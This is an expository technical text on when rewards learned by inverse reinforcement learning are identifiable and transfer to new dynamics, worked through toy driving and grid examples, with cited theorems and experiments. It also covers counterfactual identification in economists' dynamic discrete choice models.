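An optimal expert gives the least information of the three kinds. The result in the table assumes that the expert sometimes takes every optimal action, so any action it never takes must be worse. Even then, the learner can't tell how much worse. For any choice of state values, there are rewards under which the expert's actions achieve exactly those values and the other actions fall short by any amount. In the example, an optimal expert also never visits Y, so the learner can infer only that going there is worse than taking L.

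A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes, but makes larger ones less often. Let $A(s,a)$ be the value of taking $a$ minus the value of taking the best action, if the expert acts optimally afterwards. The expert then chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, the expert in the example takes L 73% of the time, and anyone who knows $\beta$ can calculate from that frequency that the actions differ in value by 1. If $\beta$ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, but the scale does not affect the best policy.

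An entropy-regularised expert, which gets a bonus for randomness, also plans for its own later randomness, so it can behave differently from an expert that does not. Skalse (2025) notes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an entropy-regularised expert may even favour an action that is suboptimal for reward alone. Yet both kinds of behaviour leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

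For the entropy-regularised expert, one can write down every reward that fits. If $\pi$ is the expert's policy and $1/\beta$ is the weight on the bonus, the rewards are

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Whichever $v$ one picks, $\pi$ is optimal for the resulting reward and $v$ gives the value of each state, including the bonus. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it, the reward has as many remaining degrees of freedom as there are states. Conversely, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that knowing $v$ would settle the reward completely. Economists meet the same free numbers in their models of dynamic choice.

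In the example with $\beta = 1$, both rewards give the start state a value of 1.31. The logarithm of 0.73 is −0.31, so the reward for L is $-0.31 + 1.31 - 0.9\,v(X)$. Setting $v(X)$ to 0 gives the true reward of 1, and setting it to 10 gives −8. The demonstrations do not show which reward is correct, because the expert has no choices to make in X.

This ambiguity matters little as long as the engineer uses the learned reward only in the source environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any reward that fits Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised behaviour ranks all policies there exactly as the true reward does. A reward that fits optimal behaviour has the same best policies as the true reward but may rank the rest wrongly. For example, if an expert always takes the best of three roads, we can't tell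 which of the other two is worse, and that can matter if the planner fails to find the best policy.

Comparisons can narrow down the reward better than demonstrations, depending on what the judges compare. Suppose judges see complete trajectories and follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under either reward in the example, taking L and then waiting in X forever has a total reward of 1, and the trajectory through Y has a total of 0. Judges would therefore prefer the trajectory through X 73% of the time under either reward, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind could not reveal the mistake.

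Comparisons of short clips would quickly reveal the difference between the true reward and the learned one. If judges compare one step of waiting in X with one step of waiting in Y, they should split evenly under the true reward but favour X 73% of the time under the learned one. If they compare the single step L with the single step R, they should choose L 73% of the time under the true reward and about 0.03% of the time under the learned one.

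Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward of each transition that can occur. Their proof compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero, so the odds of preferring the transition give its reward. People can hardly make that comparison, but comparing single transitions with each other would determine the rewards up to an added constant. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy under any dynamics.

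This is encouraging, but it requires judges to assess only what happens within the clip. If a judge watches the agent take L, sees that it is heading for X, and gives it credit for what will happen there, the ambiguity returns. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result also depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

A judge who never made mistakes would be less informative, because their answers would reveal only how they rank the outcomes. Such a judge might always prefer an outcome worth 10 to one worth 4, and the one worth 4 to one worth 0. They would give the same answers if the middle outcome were worth 6. But a certain 6 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5 on average, while a certain 4 is worse. So when outcomes depend on chance, error-free comparisons may not determine the best policy, even in the source environment.

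When a language model answers one prompt and then stops, potential shaping has no later state to move reward to. It only adds the same constant to every response's score, which is harmless. Shaping becomes a problem when the model takes many steps and people judge only the complete attempt.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

A passenger cares whether the car stops before the line or slides over it, not just whether the driver braked. Letting the reward depend on the next state can capture this, but it also creates a second, much larger ambiguity.

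Suppose hard braking on the track stops the car in time with probability 0.9 and lets it slide over the line with probability 0.1. The true reward is 1 for stopping and −4 for sliding, so braking earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.5$ on average. The driver must decide before knowing the outcome, so the decision depends only on this average. A reward of −9 for stopping and 86 for sliding has the same average, since $0.9 \times (-9) + 0.1 \times 86 = 0.5$. If changing the reward doesn't alter what follows each outcome, the driver behaves the same way under both rewards.

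In the city, the car slides with probability 0.2. The average true reward for braking falls to 0, while the average under the alternative rises to 10. Setting the reward for stopping to $1 - x$ and the reward for sliding to $9x - 4$ gives an average of $x$ in the city, for any number $x$, without changing the average on the track.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any list of values for state-action pairs, there is a reward that has the same averages as the true reward throughout the source environment, and exactly the listed averages in the target environment at every pair where the dynamics differ. For each pair, the rewards for the possible next states are unknown numbers, and source behaviour can fix at most one weighted sum of them, with the source probabilities as weights. Planning in the target uses the sum weighted by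 the target probabilities. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so fixing the first sum leaves the second free.

Skalse and Abate conclude that a reward learned from optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised behaviour is not guaranteed to transfer to different dynamics. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1 by how differently the rewards rank policies. For any behaviour in the source environment, there are two rewards that both fit it but whose distance in the target environment is arbitrarily close to 1. This holds however similar the two sets of dynamics are, which they admit may be surprising. In the braking example, if the probability of sliding rises only from 0.10 to 0.11, the average reward in the target can still be 10, but this requires a reward of −94.5 for stopping and 855.5 for sliding.

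Skalse gives a more visual example. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around, and the ground is slippery in the source environment. Trying to move right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for every step with a rightward component and −1 for every step with a leftward one. Another gives 5 for up-right but −1 for right and down-right, with the signs reversed for the mirror-image steps. On slippery ground, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards. (Skalse's own figure has 3 in place of 5, which ranks policies the same way but gives a third of the average reward.) Without slipping, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

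Potential shaping alone can cause similar trouble when the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate prove that there is again no guarantee, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. Suppose the discount factor in the three-state example falls from 0.9 to 0.88, while L and R stay the same. Waiting in X is now worth less, and the total value of L under the learned reward is −0.67. The planner therefore takes R, although L is still worth 1 under the true reward.

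### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorem about changed dynamics applies to data that depend on the reward only through the average consequences of each action. Comparisons of trajectories are different, because a judge can watch one clip in which the car stops and another in which it slides. But judges can only compare outcomes that occur in the source environment. In the three-state example, L never leads to Y before the swap. If there is no restriction on how the reward depends on the next state, no data of any kind from the source can determine the reward for that transition.

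Transfer may still often succeed without a guarantee. The true reward also fits the data, and few engineers would accept one that assigns 86 to sliding over a stop line. In practice, the outcome depends on the algorithm's inductive bias, the rule it uses to select among rewards that fit equally well.

Skalse argues that a good selection rule could not restore the guarantee alone. If the true reward can be anything, every rule selects badly for some true reward. Assumptions about the true reward are not enough alone either, because every true reward has a counterpart that fits the same source behaviour but differs badly from it in the target environment. The guarantee requires both that the true reward belong to some narrower class and that the algorithm search only that class. Skalse shows that positive results always carry over to a narrower class, but negative ones may not.

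The theorem is therefore best read as describing the case where an engineer assumes almost nothing about the reward. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action already rules out the trick with stopping and sliding. Potential shaping is still possible, but it has only one free number per state and cannot produce arbitrary values in the target. In the three-state example with a start potential of zero, the learned values of L and R after the swap always add up to 1, as −8 and 9 do, but they can still vary enough to reverse the choice.

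Limiting the size of the reward also helps, since small changes in dynamics do great damage only when rewards or potentials are very large. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee that state-action rewards within a bounded class, learned from a single expert, transfer to nearby dynamics.

A preference for simple rewards is less reliable than it may seem. Skalse suggests that a wrong discount factor might do less damage if the reward is non-zero at only a single transition, because no two such rewards differ by potential shaping. That is true only if we count transitions that never happen in the source. For rewards on state-action pairs, the three-state example has two candidates with a single non-zero entry each. One gives 1 for taking L, and the other gives $1/9$ for each step in X. Both make L worth 1 and R worth 0 in the source, but after the swap L is better under the first and R under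 the second. The first describes a driver who likes turning left, and the second a driver who likes where the left turn used to lead. They are equally simple, but knowing something about the driver might distinguish them, and so might watching the same driver at a junction where the roads lead elsewhere.

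## Removing the ambiguity with more environments or a narrower class of rewards

Suppose roadworks swap the two roads and the driver still turns left. The driver then likes turning left, and not where the left turn used to lead. In the three-state example, let $r_L$ and $r_R$ be the rewards for the two actions, and $r_X$ and $r_Y$ the rewards for each step of waiting in X and Y. An expert who takes L 73% of the time reveals that L is worth 1 more than R. Before the swap, this means

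$$(r_L - r_R) + 9\,(r_X - r_Y) = 1$$

because waiting forever from the next step on, at 1 per step, is worth 9. After the swap, R leads to X, so the second term changes sign. The expert still takes L 73% of the time, which gives

$$(r_L - r_R) - 9\,(r_X - r_Y) = 1$$

Together, the equations imply that $r_L - r_R = 1$ and $r_X = r_Y$. The wrong reward, which gives −8 for L and 1 for each step in X, satisfies the first equation but makes the left side of the second −17. Under that reward, the expert would take L about once in 24 million visits after the swap, so a few demonstrations are enough to reject it.

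An engineer who can't watch the driver anywhere else can still reduce the ambiguity by assuming something about the reward, for example that it depends only on where the car is.

### Watching the expert under different dynamics

The same reasoning works for any finite environment. If two rewards both explain an entropy-regularised expert under dynamics $P_1$, their difference has the form $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$ for some function $v$. If they also explain the expert under $P_2$, the same difference must equal $w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P_2(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s')$ for some function $w$. The remaining ambiguity is therefore the set of differences that can be written in both forms. This set always includes constant shifts, because setting $v$ and $w$ to the same constant gives the same constant difference. If it contains nothing else, the reward is identified up to a constant.

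To check this, build a matrix $M_1$ with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. Each entry is 1 if the row and column have the same state and 0 otherwise, minus $\gamma$ times the probability of moving from the row's pair to the column's state. The columns of $M_1$ are independent, so the first ambiguity set has $|S|$ dimensions, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The same holds for $M_2$, built from $P_2$. Placing the matrices side by side gives $2|S|$ columns, and the rank of the result is $2|S|$ minus the dimension of the intersection. The intersection contains only constant shifts exactly when

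$$\mathrm{rank}\,[\,M_1 \;\; M_2\,] = 2|S| - 1$$

Rolland, Viano and colleagues prove this in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for experts whose discount factors may differ. In all 100 randomly generated tests, with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the learner must recover a state-action reward up to a constant, not just up to potential shaping, for it to transfer to arbitrary new dynamics.

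The three-state example doesn't meet the condition, because its rank is 4 and the condition requires 5. No action returns to the start state in either environment, so the start state's column is the same in both matrices, with a 1 for L, a 1 for R and zeros elsewhere. We therefore can't tell from the expert's behaviour whether the same number has been added to both $r_L$ and $r_R$. Suppose a learner adds 1, making L worth 2 and R worth 1. The mistake doesn't show up with either the original roads or the swapped ones. But if R leads back to the start in a third environment, the planner will circle forever, because under the learned rewards circling is worth 10 and taking L is worth only 2. The true values are 0 for circling and 1 for L.

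Adding more environments cannot remove every ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the state evolves independently of both the agent's actions and the rest of the state. For example, a driver may love sunshine but can't change the weather, so the preference never affects how they drive. The ambiguity is harmless until a planner can influence that part of the state, as when a car can choose between a sunny valley and a cloudy one.

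A learned reward can transfer to a particular target environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that this is possible when observing another expert in the target environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards. In a grid world with random winds, no number of experts could identify the reward, but observing four experts facing different wind patterns was enough to plan optimally for other patterns.

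### Why passing the rank test is not enough

The rank condition either holds or fails, and a tiny difference between two environments can decide which. Rolland and colleagues warn that errors in the estimated dynamics can also make the result misleading. They propose checking that the second-smallest singular value of the joined matrix, which is zero when the condition fails, is large compared with the estimation error.

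Even when the engineer knows the dynamics exactly, they have only finitely many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show what can go wrong in an example with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 for each step in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it to $0.25 + \beta$. These environments satisfy the rank condition for any $\beta$ above zero.

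The reward with the opposite sign penalises the good state. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert behaves identically under both rewards. In the second, with $\beta = 0.01$, an expert in the bad state takes the better action about 50.2% of the time under the original reward and would take the same action about 49.8% of the time under the opposite one. An engineer would need to observe tens of thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart.

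In a third environment, an agent in the bad state can stay there or move to the good state permanently. A planner with the opposite reward usually stays. Averaged over the two possible starting states, it loses about 4.81 in total reward. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's printed formula puts the choice in the good state. That version would give a loss of about 1.1, whereas putting the choice in the bad state reproduces their 4.81.)

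If we ignore constant shifts, each environment in this example leaves a line of possible rewards, and the true reward is where the lines cross. With finite data, each line becomes a strip, and the closer the strips are to parallel, the longer the region where they overlap. If each strip extends a distance $w$ on either side of its line and the lines meet at angle $\theta$, the overlap reaches as far as $w/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the true reward. When $\beta$ is small, the overlap extends far enough to include the reward with the opposite sign.

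Larger environments have ambiguity sets with many dimensions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two such sets using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero, because both sets contain constant shifts. The second, $\theta_2$, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger $\theta_2$ means it holds by a wider margin.

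Suppose both experts' behaviour falls at most $\hat\varepsilon$ short of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the transfer regret under any dynamics is then at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the randomness bonus, the size of the rewards and the environments. Reducing $\theta_2$ from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 91 times larger.

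They also give a guarantee for a single expert. It uses the largest principal angle between source and target, $\theta_{\max}$, and the greatest distance $D$ between any two rewards in the allowed class:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}$$

More demonstrations reduce only the first term in the brackets. So an engineer who can observe two experts wants their environments to be very different, while one with a single expert needs the target environment to be close to the source.

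The bounds are much too loose to use for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and a weight of 1 on the entropy bonus, the two-expert bound contains a factor of $e^{20}$, almost 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that the results describe the worst case. In their windy grid world, though, the angle was a good indicator of how well the learned reward would transfer. They varied the probability of a gust from 0.01 to 1 and used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert. More frequent gusts made the two experts' environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to both test environments.

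### Choosing where to watch

If demonstrations are hard to collect but environments are easy to change, as in a driving simulator, the learner can choose where to watch the expert next. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for each candidate reward and pick the environment in which even the best compromise policy has the highest expected regret. A maze where every candidate reward leads to the same goal would not help tell them apart, so a better choice is one where the compromise policy fails completely if a less likely reward is true.

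Villin and colleagues' later method also has a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the expert is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. For each environment, they calculate how sensitive the expert's policy is to a small change in each combination of weights. Demonstrations in that environment reveal a lot about changes that would alter the expert's behaviour considerably, but no number of them can reveal anything about changes that would leave it the same, as with potential shaping.

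The learner adds up the information from all demonstrations so far. It first visits the available environments in turn, then always picks the one that would add the most to the information it already has. For a learner that has seen only the original roads in the three-state example, the swapped roads would be an excellent choice, because they reveal a difference between rewards that the original roads leave undetermined.

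After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the worst regret across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/(nm)$. The number of environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. Visiting the environments in turn has a weaker guarantee, because the learner may keep returning to many that provide the same information.

For environments outside the available set, the bound has an additional bias term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It measures how much the target depends on aspects of the reward that cannot be learned from the available environments. The road that loops back to the start is an example, because the original and swapped roads do not show the overall level of the rewards there. Only a different set of environments can remove this bias.

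Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had 10 environments to choose from and received 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst regret, in hundredths, across 1,000 environments the learners had never seen. In the "evenly different" sets, rewards transferred poorly between every pair of training environments. The "unevenly different" sets mixed similar and dissimilar environments.

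| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing the environments well helped most when some differed more than others. The table also shows that rewards transferred better than policies only when the learner had seen several environments, which qualifies the old claim that rewards transfer better. With demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the expert's actions.

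In another test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes. Choosing actively without a warm-up, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when visiting mazes in turn. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes were informative because an expert who wanders at random around an open area reveals that no part of it is better than another.

The warm-up that the theory requires made the results worse in both tests, and its proper length depends on the unknown reward. The experiments also cover only small environments that a computer can solve exactly. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features in larger environments, but have not tried this.

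The learner can also choose what kind of feedback to ask for. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) studies a teacher who selects both environments and questions for a learner. Comparisons narrow down the reward most when data is unlimited, but demonstrations narrow it down more per query when the budget is small. Even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues' more optimistic result for short fragments assumes a known form of noise. The paper's selection method produced lower regret in new environments than spreading the same budget evenly. However, machine teaching usually assumes that the teacher already knows the reward, so a learner that has to choose its own questions may do less well.

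### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the engineer has one environment but knows that the reward depends only on the state. Two such rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by $v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$, but this difference must be the same for every action, so the average value of $v$ at the next state cannot depend on the action. If only constant functions have this property, a single expert identifies the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition determines whether two experts in the same environment, one more patient than the other, identify a reward that does depend on actions.

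The condition can fail on a chessboard where an agent must move one square up, down, left or right at every step. The agent alternates between white and black squares whatever it does. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 0.9 from every black one leaves its behaviour unchanged, because each bonus, once discounted, cancels the penalty before it. But if the target environment lets the agent stand still, it may stop on a white square and collect the bonus forever. Letting it stand still in the source environment would have removed the ambiguity.

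This restriction became well known through adversarial IRL, which *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to make them harder to distinguish. The classifier's score has two parts, a reward for the state and a potential-shaping term, and the method keeps only the reward for use in other environments. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward is state-only and the dynamics satisfy a condition, a state-only reward that explains the expert works under all dynamics.

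Their condition links two states if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and requires these links to connect all states. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch correctly object that this leaves the role of actions unclear and is too weak on some readings. If every action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the two states are linked, but the expert's choices don't show which is better. Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition. It fails for the chessboard. It also fails for the three-state example, because nothing there leads back to the start.

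The theory assumes an exact fit, and results in practice are more modest. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested adversarial IRL on simulated robots whose dynamics differed from those in training. Trained in one environment, it scored 34 on a hopping robot and 16 on a running one. Training in randomly chosen environments raised the scores to 56 and 40, and training in environments chosen by their own method raised them to 52 and 35. On a swimming robot, behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, scored 130, while the best of these learned rewards scored 69. If the expert's actions also work well under the new dynamics, a learned reward only adds a chance of error.

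If a driver likes the act of turning left, assuming a state-only reward removes the ambiguity but gives the wrong answer. Such a reward can explain the left turns only as a liking for where they lead, so the planner turns right after the destinations are swapped.

Recording the last action as part of the state makes any such reward state-only. "In X after turning left" and "in X after turning right" are then different states. But the second never occurs before the swap, so the demonstrations contain no information about its reward. The state-only assumption now holds, but it no longer helps us infer the reward after the swap.

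### Known features and hard limits

A reward made up of a few known features has fewer unknowns, and economists often use similar restrictions. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm's productivity fluctuates regardless of what it does, so observing more firms can never identify an unrestricted reward. With 400 states, the rank condition required 799, but observing two firms gave only 552. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the model satisfied a version of the rank condition for features, and the method recovered the three weights exactly.

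The true reward in that simulation was a sum of those features. Suppose instead that rapid expansion also disrupts production, at a cost that rises with the square of investment. No choice of the three weights can represent this cost. The fitted weights might still predict ordinary investment well, but they would mispredict the response to a subsidy that made much larger investments attractive. The rank condition would not detect this error, because it tests whether the data determine the weights, not whether the features are right.

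Another restriction separates what an agent wants from what it must not do. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning a safety rule when the rest of the reward is known. One adds a penalty to the reward, and the other learns a cost that the agent must keep below a limit. Suppose a shortcut through a pedestrian area saves a delivery driver one minute, and a penalty worth two minutes explains why the driver avoids it. In a city where such a shortcut saves five minutes, a planner would drive through despite the penalty, whereas a limit would still forbid it.

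Yue and colleagues prove that learned costs preserve safety where the critical regions of the two environments overlap, while a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel out learned penalties. The bound on the number of samples is higher for costs than for penalties, by a factor that includes $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.9. Some rules also have exceptions. A driver who normally never crosses a solid line may do so to avoid a child, but a strict limit learned from ordinary driving would forbid it.

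### Rewards on abstracted states

In complicated environments, we may not know which features matter. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, try to learn them from several source tasks. Their method, TraIRL, uses one encoder for all the tasks to compress each state into a short list of numbers, then learns a reward on these numbers. The compressed state is meant to keep what the tasks have in common, such as the movement of a robot's body, and leave out details such as which leg is broken.

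Gui and Doshi trained it on 50 expert runs from each of two simulated two-legged runners, one with a disabled front leg and one with a disabled rear leg. They then tested it on the same robot with both legs working. Planning with the learned reward gave a return of 5,835, compared with 6,420 for an expert and 4,513 for the best competing method. With four-legged robots, it reached about 87% of the expert's return on two new combinations of disabled legs.

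Learning from several sources was essential. A reward learned only from the runner with a disabled rear leg led to a score of 533 when the front leg was disabled instead, while a reward learned from the runner with a disabled front leg led to 5,319. Gui and Doshi also found that the compressed state responded most strongly to forward speed. The true rewards in these simulators are mainly for forward speed, so the tasks suit the method well.

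In one example, the shared structure is missing. Leg 0 was disabled in both source robots but was the only working leg in the target robot. The learned reward produced a return of 152, compared with 1,655 for an expert, and the competing methods did no better. After the encoder adapted to a single expert run from the target, the return rose to 1,397, which suggests that much of the problem was recognising the new robot's states.

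TraIRL also needed a hand-written addition to its reward when the goal changed. Gui and Doshi trained it on a robot arm feeding a person, then used the learned reward for a different task, scratching an itch. The return was −20.1 with the learned reward alone, and adding a bonus for reaching the itch raised it to −3.8.

The theory behind TraIRL is weaker than its experiments. Gui and Doshi call a reward transferable if the policy it produces in the source environment visits nearly the same compressed states as the best policy in the target environment. This definition does not bound the regret of the policy the reward produces in the target. They also show that compression can make dynamics that violate Fu and colleagues' condition satisfy it, by merging a state the agent can never re-enter with one it can. This works only if the merged states have the same reward, which is a new assumption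 about what the expert wants.

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) allows the goal and the dynamics to change together. The method learns separate compressed descriptions of the dynamics and the goal, so it can combine a type of dynamics seen in one source with a goal seen in another. On four simulated robots, it achieved 93% to 97% of the expert's return on new combinations, compared with 50% to 57% for TraIRL. When only the dynamics changed, the two methods did equally well.

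However, these tests gave the learner a sample of states from an expert run in the target, amounting to 20% of that run. The simulator also supplied labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the task. On the running robot, Gui and colleagues reduced the share of target states:

| Share of the target expert's states | Return as a fraction of the expert's |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
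| 5% | 0.27 |
| None | 0.04 |

The method assumes that experts with the same goal pass through similar compressed states whatever the dynamics. This is false if, for example, a robot with a damaged leg has to hop to reach a speed that others reach by running. Gui and colleagues explain that the target states correct for such differences, which can't be learned from the sources alone. They treat transfer without any target states as outside the scope of their work.

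## Predictions that hold although the reward is not identified

An engineer who can't determine the reward may still be able to predict how the expert would respond to a particular change. In the three-state example, one candidate reward gives 1 for taking L. Another gives −8 for taking L and 1 for each step in X. If a toll of 2 is added to L and the roads stay the same, L is worth $1 - 2 = -1$ under the first reward and $-8 - 2 + 9 = -1$ under the second, where the 9 comes from the steps in X. The engineer would therefore predict under either reward that the expert will take L 27% of the time.

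Economists have worked out which predictions hold even when the reward is not identified. They estimate payoffs mainly to predict responses to untried policies. According to the Lucas critique, past behaviour alone is a poor guide to those responses.

### Bus engines and the free payoff

Economists call their version of inverse reinforcement learning dynamic discrete choice. A classic example is Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, in which a manager looks at a bus's mileage and decides whether to replace its engine. Running costs depend on mileage, and replacing the engine is expensive but resets the mileage to zero. The manager also responds to things the researcher can't see, such as whether a mechanic is free that day. The model represents these as a random payoff for each action, drawn afresh every period.

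If the random payoffs follow the extreme value distribution, the manager chooses each action exactly as often as an entropy-regularised expert would. Hao and colleagues therefore treat Rust's model and standard IRL as the same model. Economists attribute the randomness to unseen circumstances instead of an entropy bonus.

Let $r_a$ list the reward of action $a$ in every state, $P_a$ its transition probabilities, and $p_a$ how often the agent chooses it. Pick any action $J$ as a reference. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write every other reward in terms of $r_J$:

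$$r_a = A_a r_J + \log p_a - A_a \log p_J, \qquad A_a = (I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}$$

If we know the discount factor, the data determine everything on the right except $r_J$, which has one free number per state. This is the same freedom that potential shaping allows, because every change to $r_J$ corresponds to exactly one potential. If $r_J$ changes by $d$, then $r_a$ must change by $A_a d$ to leave behaviour unchanged.

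### Which predictions are safe

Kalouptsidi and colleagues call a prediction identified if it is the same for every possible $r_J$. Suppose a change in the environment turns each reward $r_a$ into $H_a r_a + g_a$. Here $g_a$ is a known amount, and $H_a$ is a known matrix that rescales or mixes the old rewards. The change may also turn $A_a$ into $\tilde A_a$. The new choice frequencies $\tilde p$ must then satisfy

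$$H_a r_a + g_a - \tilde A_a (H_J r_J + g_J) = \log \tilde p_a - \tilde A_a \log \tilde p_J$$

Substituting the earlier formula for $r_a$ leaves the unknown $r_J$ in only one term, $(H_a A_a - \tilde A_a H_J)\,r_J$. The new behaviour is therefore identified exactly when

$$H_a A_a = \tilde A_a H_J \quad \text{for every action } a$$

A known additive change, such as a toll, always passes. It leaves the dynamics alone and sets every $H_a$ to the identity matrix, so both sides equal $A_a$. Removing an action passes for the same reason, because the remaining actions keep their rewards and dynamics. (If some states disappear along with the action, the answer depends on where the agent goes instead.)

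Predictions are harder when an action is added. They hold only if the new action's reward is a weighted average of existing rewards and its dynamics are a matching combination of existing dynamics. Knowing the new action's reward is not enough, because the data do not determine the overall level of the old rewards.

Predictions usually fail when rewards change proportionally, but they hold if every reward is multiplied by the same number. For other proportional changes, all actions in a given state must have their rewards changed by the same percentage. If that percentage differs between states, the predictions hold only for certain dynamics, and if it is different in every state, they hold only if actions have no influence on what happens next.

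Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost when it starts and a fixed cost in each later period, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Researchers often set the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero to get a unique answer, but neither is zero in the simulation. The last three rows show the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

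| | True rewards | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Entry before any change | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry after a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry after a 10% cut in the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The three sets of rewards differ only by potential shaping. Attaching a potential of 10 to having operated last period turns the true rewards into the second set, and a potential of −110 turns them into the third. All three therefore fit the firm's behaviour perfectly and give the same prediction about the subsidy.

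The predictions differ for the percentage cut, although the true value of a 10% cut is exactly 0.9. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so cutting it makes entry less attractive. With the fixed cost set to zero, the estimated entry cost is so large that a 10% cut is worth 11.35, and the model predicts that the firm will repeatedly enter and leave to collect it.

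Rust's application has a similar problem. Rust wanted to know how demand for new engines would respond to their cost, and assumed that the cost of replacing an engine does not depend on its mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that without this assumption, the response to a proportional increase in the replacement cost is not identified. The response to a known additive increase would be identified, provided the increase is expressed in the same units as the estimated rewards.

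### What must stay equal when the dynamics change

If only the dynamics change, every $H_a$ is the identity matrix and the condition becomes $\tilde A_a = A_a$, or

$$(I-\gamma \tilde P_a)(I-\gamma \tilde P_J)^{-1} = (I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}$$

The individual transition probabilities may change, but the rate at which the agent's behaviour trades one action's reward against another's must stay the same. This condition is very restrictive. If the dynamics of one action stay the same, taking that action as the reference in the equation forces $\tilde P_a = P_a$ for every other action. So the condition fails if roadworks divert the left-hand road but not the right-hand one.

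Without restrictions on the reward, a change in dynamics alone is guaranteed to be harmless only where copying the expert's policy would have worked just as well. When $\tilde A_a = A_a$ and the rewards are the same, the new choice frequencies solve the same equation as the old ones, so they are the same too. An expert with the same degree of randomness would therefore behave in the target exactly as in the source.

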